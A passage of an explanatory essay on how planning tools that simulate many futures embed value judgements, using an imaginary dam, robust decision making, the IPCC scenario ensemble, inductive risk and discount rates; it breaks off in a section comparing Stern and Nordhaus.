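# Decision support and decision automation in planning tools that simulate many futures

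## What these planning tools do, and where they can take over a decision

Planning tools are computer programs that simulate how a plan would perform under different future conditions. Public bodies use them in river management, climate policy, energy, public health and disaster relief. One analysis may run each plan through hundreds or thousands of futures. Each future is a complete set of assumed conditions, such as rainfall, population and fuel price, and analysts call the set of futures an ensemble. The agencies that commission this work generally want help with a choice they will make themselves. But the software contains many smaller choices, and some of them are value judgements, which facts alone can't settle because they concern what matters, to whom and how much. The people who make those judgements may also determine much of the final choice.

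### One dam and several winters

A dam that both stores water and prevents floods needs a reservoir full enough to supply farms and cities through a dry summer but empty enough to catch water from a storm. In The Conversation's *How well managed dams and smart forecasting can limit flooding*, a former manager of flood-control reservoirs explains that releasing water ahead of a storm raises the risk of flooding downstream, while holding it back can raise the chance of a larger flood if a second storm follows.

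A rigid release rule left Lake Mendocino in Northern California with less water for a drought. In December 2012, heavy rain raised the lake high enough to require a release, because US Army Corps of Engineers policy was to drain the flood space as soon as conditions downstream allowed, whatever the forecast. The later storms of that winter never came, and a drought of several years followed. The Corps and its partners then tested using forecasts to help decide releases at the lake. According to Choi (2023), in *Weather and watershed forecasting make for dam smart water use*, the pilot ran from 2014 to 2020 and stored nearly 20 per cent more water than standard operations.

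Forecasts help, but relying on a single one can be risky. Wilson, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *A Proactive Approach for Short-Term Reservoir Operations*, a paper from the US research organisation RAND, warn that an error in predicted inflow can affect the decision to release or keep water, and leave operators worse off than if they had used no forecast. Even a perfect rain forecast would not remove the problem, since soil and snow affect how much of the rain reaches the reservoir. Choi describes work by Eric Shearer and Christine Albano, who compared storms of equal strength over 40 years at 42 western reservoirs. The share of rain that ran off varied less from storm to storm in small, low basins in Southern California than in higher ones in the Sierra Nevada. These forecasts cover the next few days, and anyone planning a dam's rules for the 2050s has much less information to use.

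For example, the managers of an imaginary dam have three possible plans for the winter. The figures are losses in millions of dollars. The losses fall on farms that run short of water in a dry or ordinary winter, and on a town below the dam in a very wet one.

| Plan | Dry winter | Ordinary winter | Very wet winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reservoir high | 5 | 0 | 120 |
| Keep it half full | 20 | 5 | 50 |
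| Keep it low | 60 | 15 | 10 |

A manager who relies on a single forecast keeps the reservoir high if it predicts an ordinary winter and low if it predicts a very wet one. No single forecast leads to the half-full plan, because that plan isn't the best choice in any of the three winters. But its worst loss is 50 million, compared with 60 and 120 million for the other two plans.

The usual way to choose between plans is to assign a probability to each future, which works if people agree on the probabilities. If the chance of a dry winter is 20 per cent and the chance of a very wet one is 5 per cent, the high reservoir has the lowest average loss, at 7 million against 10.25 million for the half-full plan. If the chance of a very wet winter is 15 per cent instead, the half-full plan does better, with an average loss of 14.75 million against 19 million. Two competent hydrologists could easily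 differ by that much about a changing climate. A disagreement about values can also change the ranking. If the chance of a very wet winter is 5 per cent but each dollar of flood loss counts as twice as bad as a dollar of lost crops, the half-full plan is slightly better, with a weighted average loss of 12.75 million against 13 million.

### Deep uncertainty

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, took the phrase "deep uncertainty" from a talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow and gave it a definition of their own. By that definition uncertainty is deep when the analysts lack an answer to any of three questions, or when the people who share the decision disagree about the answer. The questions concern:

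1. the right models of how the system works (at the dam, how much of a storm ends up in the reservoir);
2. the probabilities of the conditions that matter (how often a very wet winter comes);
3. the value of the outcomes (how a flooded street compares with a lost harvest).

Uncertainty is still deep when every party feels certain, if they are certain of different things. Disagreement about values also counts, which is less obvious but matters more for the question of who decides. Better gauges and longer records can narrow a dispute about runoff or rainfall, but they cannot settle how many acres of lost crops are as bad as a flooded street. A tool that reports one best plan must therefore rely on a judgment about that tradeoff from another source.

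### Predicting first, or testing first

The older way to use computers for such problems is called "predict, then act". Analysts agree on a model, a set of probabilities and a measure of value; the computer then ranks the plans and reports the best one. Lempert and colleagues describe this as using the computer as a calculator, and object that it encourages people to narrow their speculations so that the analysis can recommend something definite. RAND goes further in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a short statement of its current approach, and blames the habit for making experts overconfident and excluding some people from the discussion. RAND developed a rival method, so its criticism deserves some scepticism. Predicting first is sensible where the odds are well known and everyone wants the same thing, and Lempert and colleagues grant that such tools have worked very well on more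 tightly bounded problems.

Their alternative, robust decision making, begins with proposed plans. The people involved list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they cannot control, and the measures they would use to judge the results. Analysts supply the relationships that connect these, usually as a simulation model. They run each plan through a large and deliberately varied set of simulated futures, and the computer searches for futures in which a promising plan does badly. People look at what those futures have in common, change the plan or invent another, and test it against the set again.

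At the imaginary dam, the half-full plan does worst in very wet winters, so somebody might propose keeping the reservoir fairly high and starting releases early whenever several forecasts agree on a large storm. The next step is to add this plan to the table as a new row and search for futures in which it fails, such as one where all the forecasts miss a storm. Lempert and colleagues expect the process to produce plans like this, which change course as information arrives, in most cases. In their own demonstration, on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, they rejected a series of candidates before reaching a strategy that sets ten-year environmental milestones and adjusts policy each year to meet them, within limits on cost. The strategy did well under four different sets of values but still failed in a few futures. The method shows decision makers those failures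 so that they can choose whether to accept the risk.

The quality of the test depends on which futures the ensemble includes. Lempert and colleagues consider it worse to leave out a future that matters than to include an impossible one, because people can discard an implausible future once it turns out to affect the result, but they can't examine one that was left out.

Lempert and colleagues call a plan robust if it performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, as judged by the different parties. Several formulas can score robustness, and they do not always favour the same plan. The idea itself leans toward caution. Lempert and colleagues concede that entrepreneurs, or leaders of a group with a serious grievance, may care most about the few futures in which they could gain a great deal, and may count a safe, middling result as failure. Robust decision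 making removes the need to agree on a forecast, but it still involves value judgements, including the preference for robustness.

### From the first assumption to the open gate

An analysis has seven stages. Analysts choose which futures to simulate, then score the outcomes on one or more objectives, which are the quantities the tool tries to raise or lower, such as deaths or water delivered. They combine the scores across futures, and sometimes across objectives, then shortlist plans and present them. Someone then chooses a plan, and a person or an automated system carries it out.

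Decision support means using a tool to inform a choice that people still make. Decision automation means using a tool to select or carry out the choice, whether or not a person formally approves it. An agency can lean toward support at some stages of the process and toward automation at others.

| Stage | Closer to decision support | Closer to decision automation |
|---|---|---|
| Choose futures | Farmers and townspeople add the winters they fear | The software draws winters from a default range |
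| Score outcomes | The parties decide which losses count | The model counts only losses with a market price |
| Combine scores | Farm and town losses stay in separate columns | A preset formula adds them together |
| Shortlist plans | People can restore a plan that the search dropped | The search drops plans and keeps no record |
| Present plans | People can sort and inspect the list as they like | The screen shows one plan marked "best" |
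| Choose | Officials compare plans and can refuse them all | Officials approve the top plan as a matter of routine |
| Act | An operator opens the gates | The gates open when the water crosses a trigger, a threshold fixed in advance |

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes such mixtures by dividing what a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between functions in the same system. Software at the dam might read every gauge and run every simulation while an operator still turns the key that opens the gates. Someone who saw only the operator turning the key could conclude that people make the decisions there.

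The four functions don't quite fit planning tools. In many machines, analysing information involves few value judgements, and the step that needs more care is selecting an action. In a planning tool, the analysis already includes scoring, and a score depends on a view of what counts as a loss. An agency could leave the final decision entirely to people and still have automated the judgement between the farms and the town. The model's main test for a design is how automation affects human performance, and its secondary tests include reliability and the consequences of the machine's actions. A release formula could pass all of these tests and still favour one bank of the river. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, which applies to planning tools too. An official who used to weigh plans and now checks a recommendation has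 a different job, and may develop automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

### Who draws up the table, and who picks the row

Decision theorists call a grid like the one for the imaginary dam a state-consequence matrix. Its rows are plans, its columns are possible states of the world, and its cells hold the results. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, uses it to distinguish structuring a decision from choosing. Structuring means producing the grid by thinking of the plans, dividing up the possible futures and working out the results. Choosing means picking a row once the grid exists. He observes that philosophers have written much more about choosing than about structuring, and suggests that the deeper the uncertainty, the more of the difficulty lies in structuring.

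In the dam example, if the analysts leave out the very wet winter, perhaps because the local records contain none, the high reservoir has the smallest loss in both remaining columns. The official who reads that table and signs for the high reservoir has made the decision in the legal sense, but almost any sensible person with the same table would have signed the same thing. Leaving out a row can also determine the decision. If nobody thought of the half-full plan, the official can't choose it from the table, however carefully they read it.

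Real structuring choices are usually less crude than a missing column. Helgeson takes one example from Brown and colleagues, who studied the reservoirs that supply metropolitan Boston. They divided possible future climates into those in which the system would meet demand in full with at least 95 per cent reliability in any given year and those in which it would not. This makes a complicated problem easier to understand, but it also groups a system with 90 per cent reliability with one at 30 per cent. That difference matters a lot to people who could run out of water, and someone who has only the two categories to work with cannot take account of it.

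The final choice from a shortlist can still matter. In another study that Helgeson discusses, Quinn and colleagues searched for ways to run four linked reservoirs on Vietnam's Red River, each requiring 176 separate settings. They looked for those that offered the best available trade-offs between hydropower, water for farms and flood protection for Hanoi. Subtly different ways of posing the problem could produce significantly different shortlists. But Helgeson also notes that someone with such a shortlist may still be very far from a choice. The person who picks from it has real power if the remaining plans differ widely in how safe they leave Hanoi. If the plans are nearly identical, or one is better than the rest on every count, whoever made the list holds that power, which political scientists call agenda control.

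Helgeson does not claim that the line between the two tasks is sharp. People can make a provisional choice, dislike what it reveals, and go back to change the grid. Being able to go back probably matters more than giving final approval. An official who can ask for another run with a wetter winter has much of the control over the decision, even if software did all the arithmetic.

### When a choice is morally significant

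Many choices in a planning tool are only technical, such as the file format or the colours on a map. A choice is morally significant when it affects who bears a loss, how much risk some people impose on others, or whether the people affected had a say.

The first of these is easy to miss in an average. With a 5 per cent chance of a very wet winter, the average loss is 7 million under the high reservoir and 10.25 million under the half-full plan. The high reservoir cuts the farms' average loss from 7.75 million to 1 million but raises the town's from 2.5 million to 6 million. Its overall average is lower because it moves losses from the farms to the town. There may be good reasons to accept that, but the lower average is not by itself a good reason.

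Exposing people to risk matters even when no loss follows. If the town stays dry through ten mild winters, its residents have still lived for ten years under a danger that somebody else set for them, and their luck does not show that the plan was fair. Consent also matters. A farmer who sold the right to flood a field knew the terms and was paid, while a tenant who first learns of the release rule when their home floods had no chance to agree to it, even if both suffer the same damage.

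By this test, even some choices that seem routine matter. In a Californian water study by Groves and Lempert, which Helgeson also describes, the analysts simulated 500 futures by varying 16 uncertain inputs. The size of such a sample can depend on the available computing power, and a small sample can miss the rare combination of conditions in which a plan fails a particular group of people.

Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that the final selection rests on moral and political judgement, and that picking a plan implicitly treats some futures and some values as unimportant. They want decision makers to know which ones. They also think people should make these judgements about specific plans rather than in the abstract, because decision makers are often most comfortable doing it that way. The advice is reasonable, but analysts produce specific plans late in the process. A resident of the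 town comparing three of them at a public meeting cannot tell from the plans alone which winters the analysts left out.

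## Choosing which futures to simulate, and whether that choice can be neutral

Analysts choose a set of futures at the start, and every later stage of the analysis uses only those. They can build this ensemble by sampling the inputs of one model, by collecting runs from many teams, or by writing a few storylines and attaching numbers to them. Each method gives different people control over which futures are included, and large projects often combine all three.

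### Sampling, collecting and writing

Analysts with a single simulation model usually sample its inputs. They list the uncertain ones, set a range for each, and have a computer draw hundreds of combinations. The method is not fully impartial, because people choose the inputs, the ranges and the sample size, even though a random-number generator picks the individual futures. For example, if a town floods only when rainfall and soil moisture are both in the top 5 per cent of their ranges, and the computer draws the two independently, about one future in 400 includes a flood. A sample of 500 then has a 29 per cent chance of containing none. Drawing the two independently is also a choice, and probably a bad one here, because heavy rain and wet soil tend to occur together.

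When several teams have built rival models of the same system, an organiser can collect their runs into an ensemble. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, describes how this works for models of the physical climate. The ensemble usually consists of models from whichever teams choose to take part, an arrangement that the climate scientist Reto Knutti calls "model democracy". Organisers rarely screen the models because there is no agreed way to rank them, but only institutes that can afford a climate model can take part.

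A small group can write storylines, at first without a computer. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, widely used in climate research, are five accounts of how society might develop this century. *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* (Nappo, 2026) lists them: a turn toward sustainability, a middle road, regional rivalry, inequality, and development on fossil fuels. Modellers attach figures for population, income and urban growth. People can read and argue about five stories in an afternoon, which they can't do with 500 rows of inputs, but five stories inevitably leave out a great deal.

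### Who disappears with a missing future

Leaving the very wet winter out of the dam's table favours the high reservoir. The table also then shows no losses for the town under any plan, and no later stage can correct this. If an official thinks a flooded home matters ten times as much as a lost crop and enters that weight, the ranking won't change. A public meeting won't help much either if residents see only winters in which they stay dry.

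Much larger analyses have similar gaps. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. In *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation*, the economist Richard Tol (2022) complains that the scenarios in its reports contain no civil or international wars, and that poor countries always grow quickly. He blames politics, because governments approve the reports and a projection of stagnation in some region might look like an admission of failure by the governments there. His reading of their motives is hard to check. Whatever the cause, if an ensemble has no hostile borders, a plan that depends on fuel crossing one looks sound, and the results leave out the people who would lose electricity.

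### The IPCC's open call

The IPCC's Working Group III reviews ways of cutting emissions, and its ensemble of emission scenarios is probably the most influential of its kind. Most of the global scenarios come from integrated assessment models, which combine simplified models of the economy, energy, land use and climate. Modellers set a target, such as limiting warming to 1.5°C, and the model computes a low-cost way to meet it, usually over the period to 2100.

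The IPCC used to choose these scenarios itself, and Nappo traces how it stopped. For a special report in 2000, it commissioned forty scenarios, with the stated aim of covering a wide variety of emission paths. Criticism of the models grew, and some participants at a 2005 workshop saw a potential conflict of interest in the IPCC both creating and assessing scenarios. The IPCC withdrew in steps. It still supplied the baselines (the no-policy futures against which modellers measure a policy) for its fourth assessment, but stopped supplying them from the fifth.

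For its sixth assessment, whose Working Group III report came out in 2022, the IPCC issued a public call for scenarios. Each submission had to include figures for major greenhouse gases and energy sources that fit the historical record. Each team could submit any number of scenarios. Teams submitted more than 2,000 global scenarios, and nearly 1,700 met these requirements. The report's authors sorted 1,202 of those by the warming they would cause, and stated that the IPCC was neutral about the assumptions behind the scenarios.

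The IPCC's mandate is to be relevant to policy but neutral about it. Working Group III tries to stay neutral by not choosing whose scenarios to assess or which questions they should answer. Working Group I, which covers the physical climate, has the same mandate, but its projects follow strict rules on which experiments count and what each model may contribute, so that no one model dominates.

An ensemble open to any team with a suitable model still supports some strong conclusions. No scenario in the sixth assessment keeps warming to 1.5°C with emissions that peak after 2025. Many teams had looked for workable routes, including ones with delayed action, so the lack of any such scenario is good evidence that early cuts matter. But a team that submits a hundred runs counts a hundred times in the averages, and Nappo concludes that neither the average scenario nor the middle half of the range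 has any meaning as a probability.

Governments have still used the averages. In 2022, Working Group III reported that emissions fall by 43 per cent by 2030 in modelled pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C. Kanitkar and Jayaraman (2025), in *Climate Justice and Equitable Futures*, trace how this figure was used. It was the median of 97 scenarios, with a reported range of 34 to 60 per cent after 5 per cent was trimmed from each end. Later that year, the UN climate conference at Sharm el-Sheikh cited the figure as what limiting warming requires, which turned a summary of modellers' submissions into a demand on countries.

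### What an open call misses

About 90 per cent of the scenarios in the IPCC's sixth assessment start from the middle-of-the-road storyline, though nobody at the IPCC decided on that share. Many modellers probably consider this storyline the most plausible. Models also produce low-warming solutions more easily under it than under regional rivalry or fossil-fuelled growth, so attempts at those harsher storylines are less likely to yield a scenario that reaches the database. The scenarios' population assumptions are similarly narrow, with the middle half clustered around slightly more than 9 billion people in 2100, while the United Nations projection of 2019 had a median of nearly 11 billion.

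Nappo argues that the main findings on early action still hold despite this, because even the middle road without climate policy leads to far more warming than the Paris Agreement allows. Advice on how to cut emissions is less reliable. A strategy that needs heavy upfront investment and close cooperation between countries, such as nuclear power, may be cheapest on the middle road but could lock a government into a bad investment in a world of regional conflict. A government that has to plan for such a world has few scenarios to consult.

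The ensemble also represents regional differences poorly. The sixth assessment compared two pathways from the same model, and the one with more international cooperation reached 1.5°C at a considerably lower total cost, but the comparison doesn't show which countries would pay. Nappo also describes a study of Brazilian biofuel by Köberle and colleagues, in which global models underrepresented the country's existing chain of sugarcane farms, mills and distilleries, while a regional model left out savings that depend on what other countries do. Each type of model could correct the other, but under an open call nobody is responsible for pairing them.

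Former IPCC authors have proposed two opposing reforms. In the "structured ensemble" of Peters and colleagues, modelling teams would run coordinated comparison projects under a central body like the one that oversees physical climate modelling. Reviewers would approve each project's research questions and protocols beforehand. The central body could require a range of storylines and even a project on equity, but it would also have to decide which questions deserve an answer, the responsibility the IPCC gave up after 2005. Peters and colleagues would still admit individual studies, so some imbalance would remain.

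Pirani and colleagues would instead open the database while teams are still submitting to it and let the research community check it. Modellers could see the gaps in this "living database" and fill them, though the proposal gives them little reason to. More seriously, Nappo argues that agreement between teams counts as evidence partly because they submit without seeing each other's work, and that teams able to watch the database grow might adjust their submissions to push a result. He leaves the choice between these reforms open. Only the structured ensemble makes anyone responsible for a missing future, and that seems a good enough reason to prefer it, even if it means a good deal of argument about who sits on the central body.

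### Rich and poor regions in 556 scenarios

*Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman, 2024) compares income, energy use, emissions and carbon removal across regions up to 2050 in the ensemble's scenarios. Of the 700 scenarios that fit the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement, it covers the 556 that split the world into ten regions. In all 556, today's global inequalities in income, energy use and emissions continue.

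Kanitkar and Jayaraman give income per person for the scenarios that hold warming to about 1.5°C, in 2010 dollars adjusted for price differences between regions.

| | 2020 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Richest region | 55,000 | 72,000 |
| Poorest region | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Difference | 52,000 | 63,000 |
| Ratio | about 18 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

Inequality grows here if measured by the difference, which widens by 11,000 dollars, but shrinks if measured by the ratio, which falls by more than half. This helps explain why Tol can make the opposite complaint, that IPCC scenarios assume incomes will converge although historical data show no convergence. Kanitkar and her colleagues are asking whether the projected world is fair, while Tol is asking whether it is likely. Both complaints can be correct because the IPCC presents its scenarios as neither forecasts nor recommendations, though a hurried reader can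 mistake them for either.

The energy results are harder to defend. In the scenarios, people in North America and the rich countries of the Pacific still burn more fossil fuel per head in 2050 than people anywhere else. When the target loosens from 1.5°C to 2°C, much of the extra room for emissions goes to developed countries. Most carbon removal takes place in developing countries. In the two models that contributed the most scenarios, sub-Saharan Africa makes the fastest cuts of any region between 2020 and 2030.

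A model that minimises global cost can divide emissions cuts unevenly between regions without any modeller intending it, because it puts each cut wherever it is cheapest. If planting trees in Asia costs less than replacing gas in North America, the model assigns the tree planting to Asia. The modellers also did not require that everyone has enough to eat. They check hunger afterwards, and the number of people at risk rises in the stricter scenarios, which use a lot of land to absorb carbon.

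Kanitkar and Jayaraman trace part of the problem to the database's entry rules. A scenario had to have an underlying model, run to 2100, and cover energy and land use. These rules excluded any study that stopped in 2050, even if it divided the remaining emissions fairly. Kanitkar and Jayaraman also calculate that 49 per cent of the 556 scenarios came from two institutions, one in Germany and one in Austria. The Austrian one, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, also ran the database.

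They constructed alternatives in which developed countries cut emissions faster and developing countries get more time. Total emissions from 2020 to 2050 barely change, at 487 or 488 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide compared with 486 billion in the IPCC's median scenario. So the global limit does not determine how countries divide the emissions. The arithmetic does not show whether rich countries could cut that fast, which an integrated assessment model is at least meant to represent.

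### What the modellers say

Modellers' standard defence is that the pathways show where emissions cuts are cheapest and are "agnostic" about who should pay for them. *Fairness considerations in global mitigation investments* gives this defence and works out fair shares of investment on the basis that a rich country could finance a solar plant in a poor one. The defence is economically sound, but it relies on transfers that governments would have to agree to.

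Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures*, put those transfers at a few hundred billion to trillions of dollars and note how politically contested they are. Many of these authors build or use the models themselves, several at the Austrian institute, and they concede much of the criticism. Modelling teams work mostly in Europe, North America and Japan. When a storyline does not specify how countries share the effort, a model tends to default to the lowest cost, although modellers could instruct it otherwise. They write that working out fair shares afterwards cannot repair a scenario built without considering them. They want effort-sharing in scenarios from the start, more attention to how much energy a decent life requires, and a real role in scenario design for communities that have had none.

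Their best example, though, is about how people used an ensemble. The European Union's scientific advisory board on climate change judged a set of scenarios for 2040 on feasibility and international fairness, and took account of Europe's large past emissions. It advised a cut of 90 to 95 per cent from 1990 levels, which was stricter than the median it could have recommended. Because the board made its value judgement openly, anyone who disagrees knows what to dispute.

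For *Expert perspectives on incorporating justice considerations into integrated assessment modelling* (2025), Low, Brutschin and colleagues interviewed 39 experts in the second half of 2023: 18 modellers, 9 scholars from fields such as social science and law, and 12 people who work between modellers and users. Some wanted to improve the global models themselves, for example with better data on households. Others wanted to link them to national and local models and involve users in the design. Still others thought that much of justice is hard to quantify, and that global models should have a smaller role, with more left to citizens' panels and other methods. People with this view worry that a crude number for a community's interests could be worse than none, because it gives the impression that somebody has consulted the community.

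Modellers in the interviews understood why Kanitkar and her colleagues wanted pathways from the global South, but doubted that the process could cope if every country, industry and city defined its own fair share. That difficulty is real, but cost minimisation also divides the effort in a way that no country voted for. Supporters of all three approaches agreed on the need for more openness about assumptions, a much wider range of scenarios, more user involvement and more modelling capacity in the global South. Most of the 39 interviewees had worked with these models, so this is mainly agreement among insiders.

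### How much evidence a future needs

Even a wider range needs a limit, and whoever sets it must decide which futures are credible enough to include. Philosophers of science have argued about such decisions since the 1950s. They call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", and they debate whether it defeats the value-free ideal, the principle that moral and political values should play no part in justifying a scientific finding.

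Richard Rudner's classic 1953 argument is that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Heather Douglas later applied this to studies of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in animals. A lenient statistical test produces more false alarms, which burden industry with needless regulation, while a strict one misses more real effects, which harms public health. *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2025) sets out both versions before criticising them.

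The dam example has the same structure. Suppose the managers always pick the plan with the smallest worst loss. If the table includes the very wet winter, they keep the reservoir half full. But if such a winter can't happen, farms lose an extra 15 million dollars in every dry winter and 5 million in every ordinary one for no benefit. If it can happen but the analysts left it out, the managers keep the reservoir high, and the town loses 120 million instead of 50 million when the storm comes. Requiring stronger evidence before adding the wet winter therefore protects the farms but puts the town at greater risk. Lempert and colleagues' advice to include doubtful futures relies on people reviewing the results. If a tool applied a fixed rule without that review, an absurd future would determine the plan.

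### Probabilities and hedges

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let each user decide what to do with it. This is useful because one estimate of flood risk may serve an insurer, a farmer and a hospital, who have different things to lose. Rudner had already objected that stating a probability means accepting a claim about that probability. Hatchwell, among others, still supports Jeffrey's reply, in *Individual values and inductive risk*. But planners turn to large ensembles mostly when experts can't agree on the probabilities, which makes Jeffrey's advice hard to follow.

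Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists can avoid value judgments by weakening a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. They can give a range, call an outcome possible, or state what follows if certain assumptions hold. He pointed to the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty as an example. This is a good answer for reported findings. Hydrologists who disagree about runoff can publish the whole range without taking sides between the farms and the town.

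Hedging has drawbacks, however. Analysts who hedge more are less likely to be wrong, but they also tell readers less, and how far they should go depends partly on what users stand to lose from a vague answer. Users may also drop the hedge, as happened with the 43 per cent figure, which Working Group III had tied to "modelled pathways". A larger problem for planning tools is that hedging can only qualify results for futures that were simulated. The IPCC's warning that its scenarios do not cover all possible futures is true, but readers can't learn from it which futures are missing or who would suffer in them.

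Uygun Tunç and Tunç attack the inductive-risk argument more directly. They argue that it adds nothing to the familiar point that scientists can be wrong, and that bringing in social values would make matters worse because people have no shared way to settle disagreements about them. They also separate the evidence needed to support a scientific claim from the evidence needed to justify an action. This is persuasive for research that can wait for more data, but less so for advice with a deadline. They concede that a narrower form of the argument keeps some force in scientific policy advice, which includes the use of planning tools, despite the usual objections. *The Risk of Using Inductive Risk to Challenge the Value-Free Ideal* (2022) raises a different doubt by pointing out that Rudner's followers and their opponents both assume that values should never determine what counts as evidence.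 Someone can therefore accept that the harm a very wet winter would do to the town is a reason to simulate one, while denying that it is evidence that one will come.

### Values inside the model

Eric Winsberg, a philosopher who studies climate models, thinks both replies address the problem too late. Over decades, modellers decide which processes to represent first and which errors to tolerate, based on what people most want to predict at the time. A team that works hardest on global temperature may model rainfall less well. Any probability or range the model produces reflects these priorities, and nobody can remove their influence afterwards, because no one person remembers them all.

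Pachauri and colleagues give practical support from economics. Modellers often take continuous growth for granted, and this convention can come to look like a technical necessity. Many models assume a single global carbon price, often as a diagnostic device, which readers sometimes mistake for a policy proposal. Discount rates and welfare weights, which determine how much future people and poorer people count, also raise questions.

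These examples also limit Winsberg's conclusion. Once someone has identified an assumption, modellers can change it and rerun the model, and some of Low and colleagues' interviewees reported good progress of this kind on discount rates. So analysts can often disclose the biggest value judgements. Winsberg is more convincing about the thousands of small decisions, though many of those concern computing time or missing data and involve no view about what matters. Even those decisions can harm someone, which is a reason to compare models from teams with different priorities.

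### Experts as mapmakers

If analysts can't remove values, they might display several sets of them. Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch proposed in 2015 that experts act as cartographers of policy, laying out alternative pathways with the costs, side effects and value assumptions of each, and leaving the choice to the public and its representatives. People often revise a goal once they see what reaching it involves, so Edenhofer and Kowarsch expect experts to revise the pathways after the discussion.

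The IPCC does something similar. For its sixth assessment, it picked from the large ensemble five illustrative pathways that reach similar temperature goals by different means, and two more that show where current or moderate policies lead. Nappo reports that it applied stricter checks against the historical record, then looked for relevance to the rest of the report and for consistency between strategy and storyline. Seven pathways are few enough to debate, but the IPCC could choose only from those that modelling teams had submitted, and a short list can give the impression that no other pathways exist. The proposal works best if people outside the modelling teams can ask for a missing pathway, rather than having to build it themselves as Kanitkar and Jayaraman did.

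### Keeping every credible theory

Manski, an econometrician, proposes working out every possibility that the data and some believable assumptions leave open, and choosing a policy with all of them in view. He thinks philosophers were wrong to assume that a scientist must accept one hypothesis and reject the others. Stronger assumptions give more precise answers, but those answers deserve less trust. In one of his examples, records from three clinicians give ranges of 40 to 70, 20 to 60 and 50 to 100 per cent for a patient's chance of survival. If the chance is the same in all three groups of patients, it must lie where the ranges overlap, between 50 and 60 per cent. Without that assumption, each group's chance could be anywhere in its own range.

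Manski compares plans by their regret, the gap between a plan's result in a given future and the best result that any listed plan achieves in that future. For a choice that rests on sample data, average regret is the probability of choosing wrongly multiplied by the loss from that mistake. This measure meets Douglas's demand that the harm of errors should count. Medical trials conventionally allow a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of missing a real effect, and Manski points out that the theory of testing does not justify those numbers. If engineers tested a dam wall by the same convention, they could end up guarding more strictly against the less expensive mistake. A 5 per cent chance of condemning a sound wall, with 10 million dollars of needless repairs, would give an average regret of half a million dollars, while a 20 per cent chance of passing a weak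 wall, with 200 million dollars of flood damage, would give 40 million.

Manski also proposes a division of labour in which society decides what counts as welfare and researchers list the possible states of the world. This separates the two roles more clearly than most arrangements in use, and Rudner's premise no longer applies because nobody has to accept a single theory. His problem remains, however, because researchers must still decide when a possibility is credible enough to list. If the rule is to minimise the largest regret, adding a single future can change which plan is chosen. Manski calls the choice of states subjective, though not arbitrary, and his method covers only possibilities that somebody has thought of.

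So analysts can report findings without taking sides where they can state the uncertainty, but they can't choose futures without affecting who is protected if they are wrong. That choice remains under the IPCC's open call, which leaves much of it to the institutes that submit the most runs. If analysts at the dam leave out the very wet winter, they can at least record the omission, their evidence for it, and the fact that the town carries the risk if they are wrong. Residents who read that note can then ask for another run.

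## Weighing people and generations inside the model

Once analysts have chosen their futures, they must score what happens in each one. Many integrated assessment models add up everyone's gains and losses, over a century or more, into a single number. Modellers must therefore decide how much a loss in 2125 counts relative to a loss today, and how much a loss in a poor country counts relative to a loss in a rich one. They enter each decision as a few numbers in the code, which most people who read the results never see.

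### How the sum works

The economist William Nordhaus developed one of the best-known models of this kind, RICE, which divides the world into 12 regions. For each region and period, RICE calculates consumption per person after subtracting the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. It then converts consumption into utility, a measure of how well off a person is. The utility curve flattens as people get richer, so an extra dollar adds less for a rich person than for a poor one. Finally, the model adds the utilities together with what economists call a social welfare function:

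W = the sum, over all regions and years, of L × α × u(x) ÷ (1 + ρ)^t

Here L is a region's population, x its consumption per person, u(x) the utility of that consumption, α the region's welfare weight, t the number of years from the start, and ρ the yearly rate at which the weight on later utility falls. The computer searches for the emissions cuts that maximize W and reports the carbon price (a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide) that would produce those cuts. The price that economists call "optimal" is optimal only for the chosen α, ρ and utility curve.

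### A dollar in a hundred years

Emissions cuts and flood walls cost money early and pay off late, so the discount rate matters a great deal to them. Economists usually build the rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, who worked on the theory of saving in the 1920s:

r = ρ + ηg

- r is the discount rate on money.
- ρ (rho) is the rate of pure time preference, which reduces the value of later people's utility simply because it comes later.
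- η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. If η is 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of their next dollar.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

For example, suppose a flood will do $1 million of damage in 100 years, ρ is 0.1 per cent, η is 1 and g is 1.3 per cent. People will then be about 3.6 times as rich as today, so each dollar they lose matters about 27 per cent as much. Pure time preference reduces its value by roughly another tenth. The damage is therefore worth about $249,000 today, equivalent to a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. At 5.5 per cent, it is worth about $4,700. If a $100,000 wall could prevent the flood, a city would build it at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

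### Stern against Nordhaus

The lower rate comes from the Stern Review, Nicholas Stern's 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) describes 1.4 per cent as much lower than the rates in traditional climate-economic models. Stern saw no ethical reason to give people less weight because they are born later. He set ρ at 0.1 per cent only to allow for the chance that an unrelated disaster wipes out humanity first, and used the same η and g as in the flood example. The Review called for large and immediate emissions cuts.

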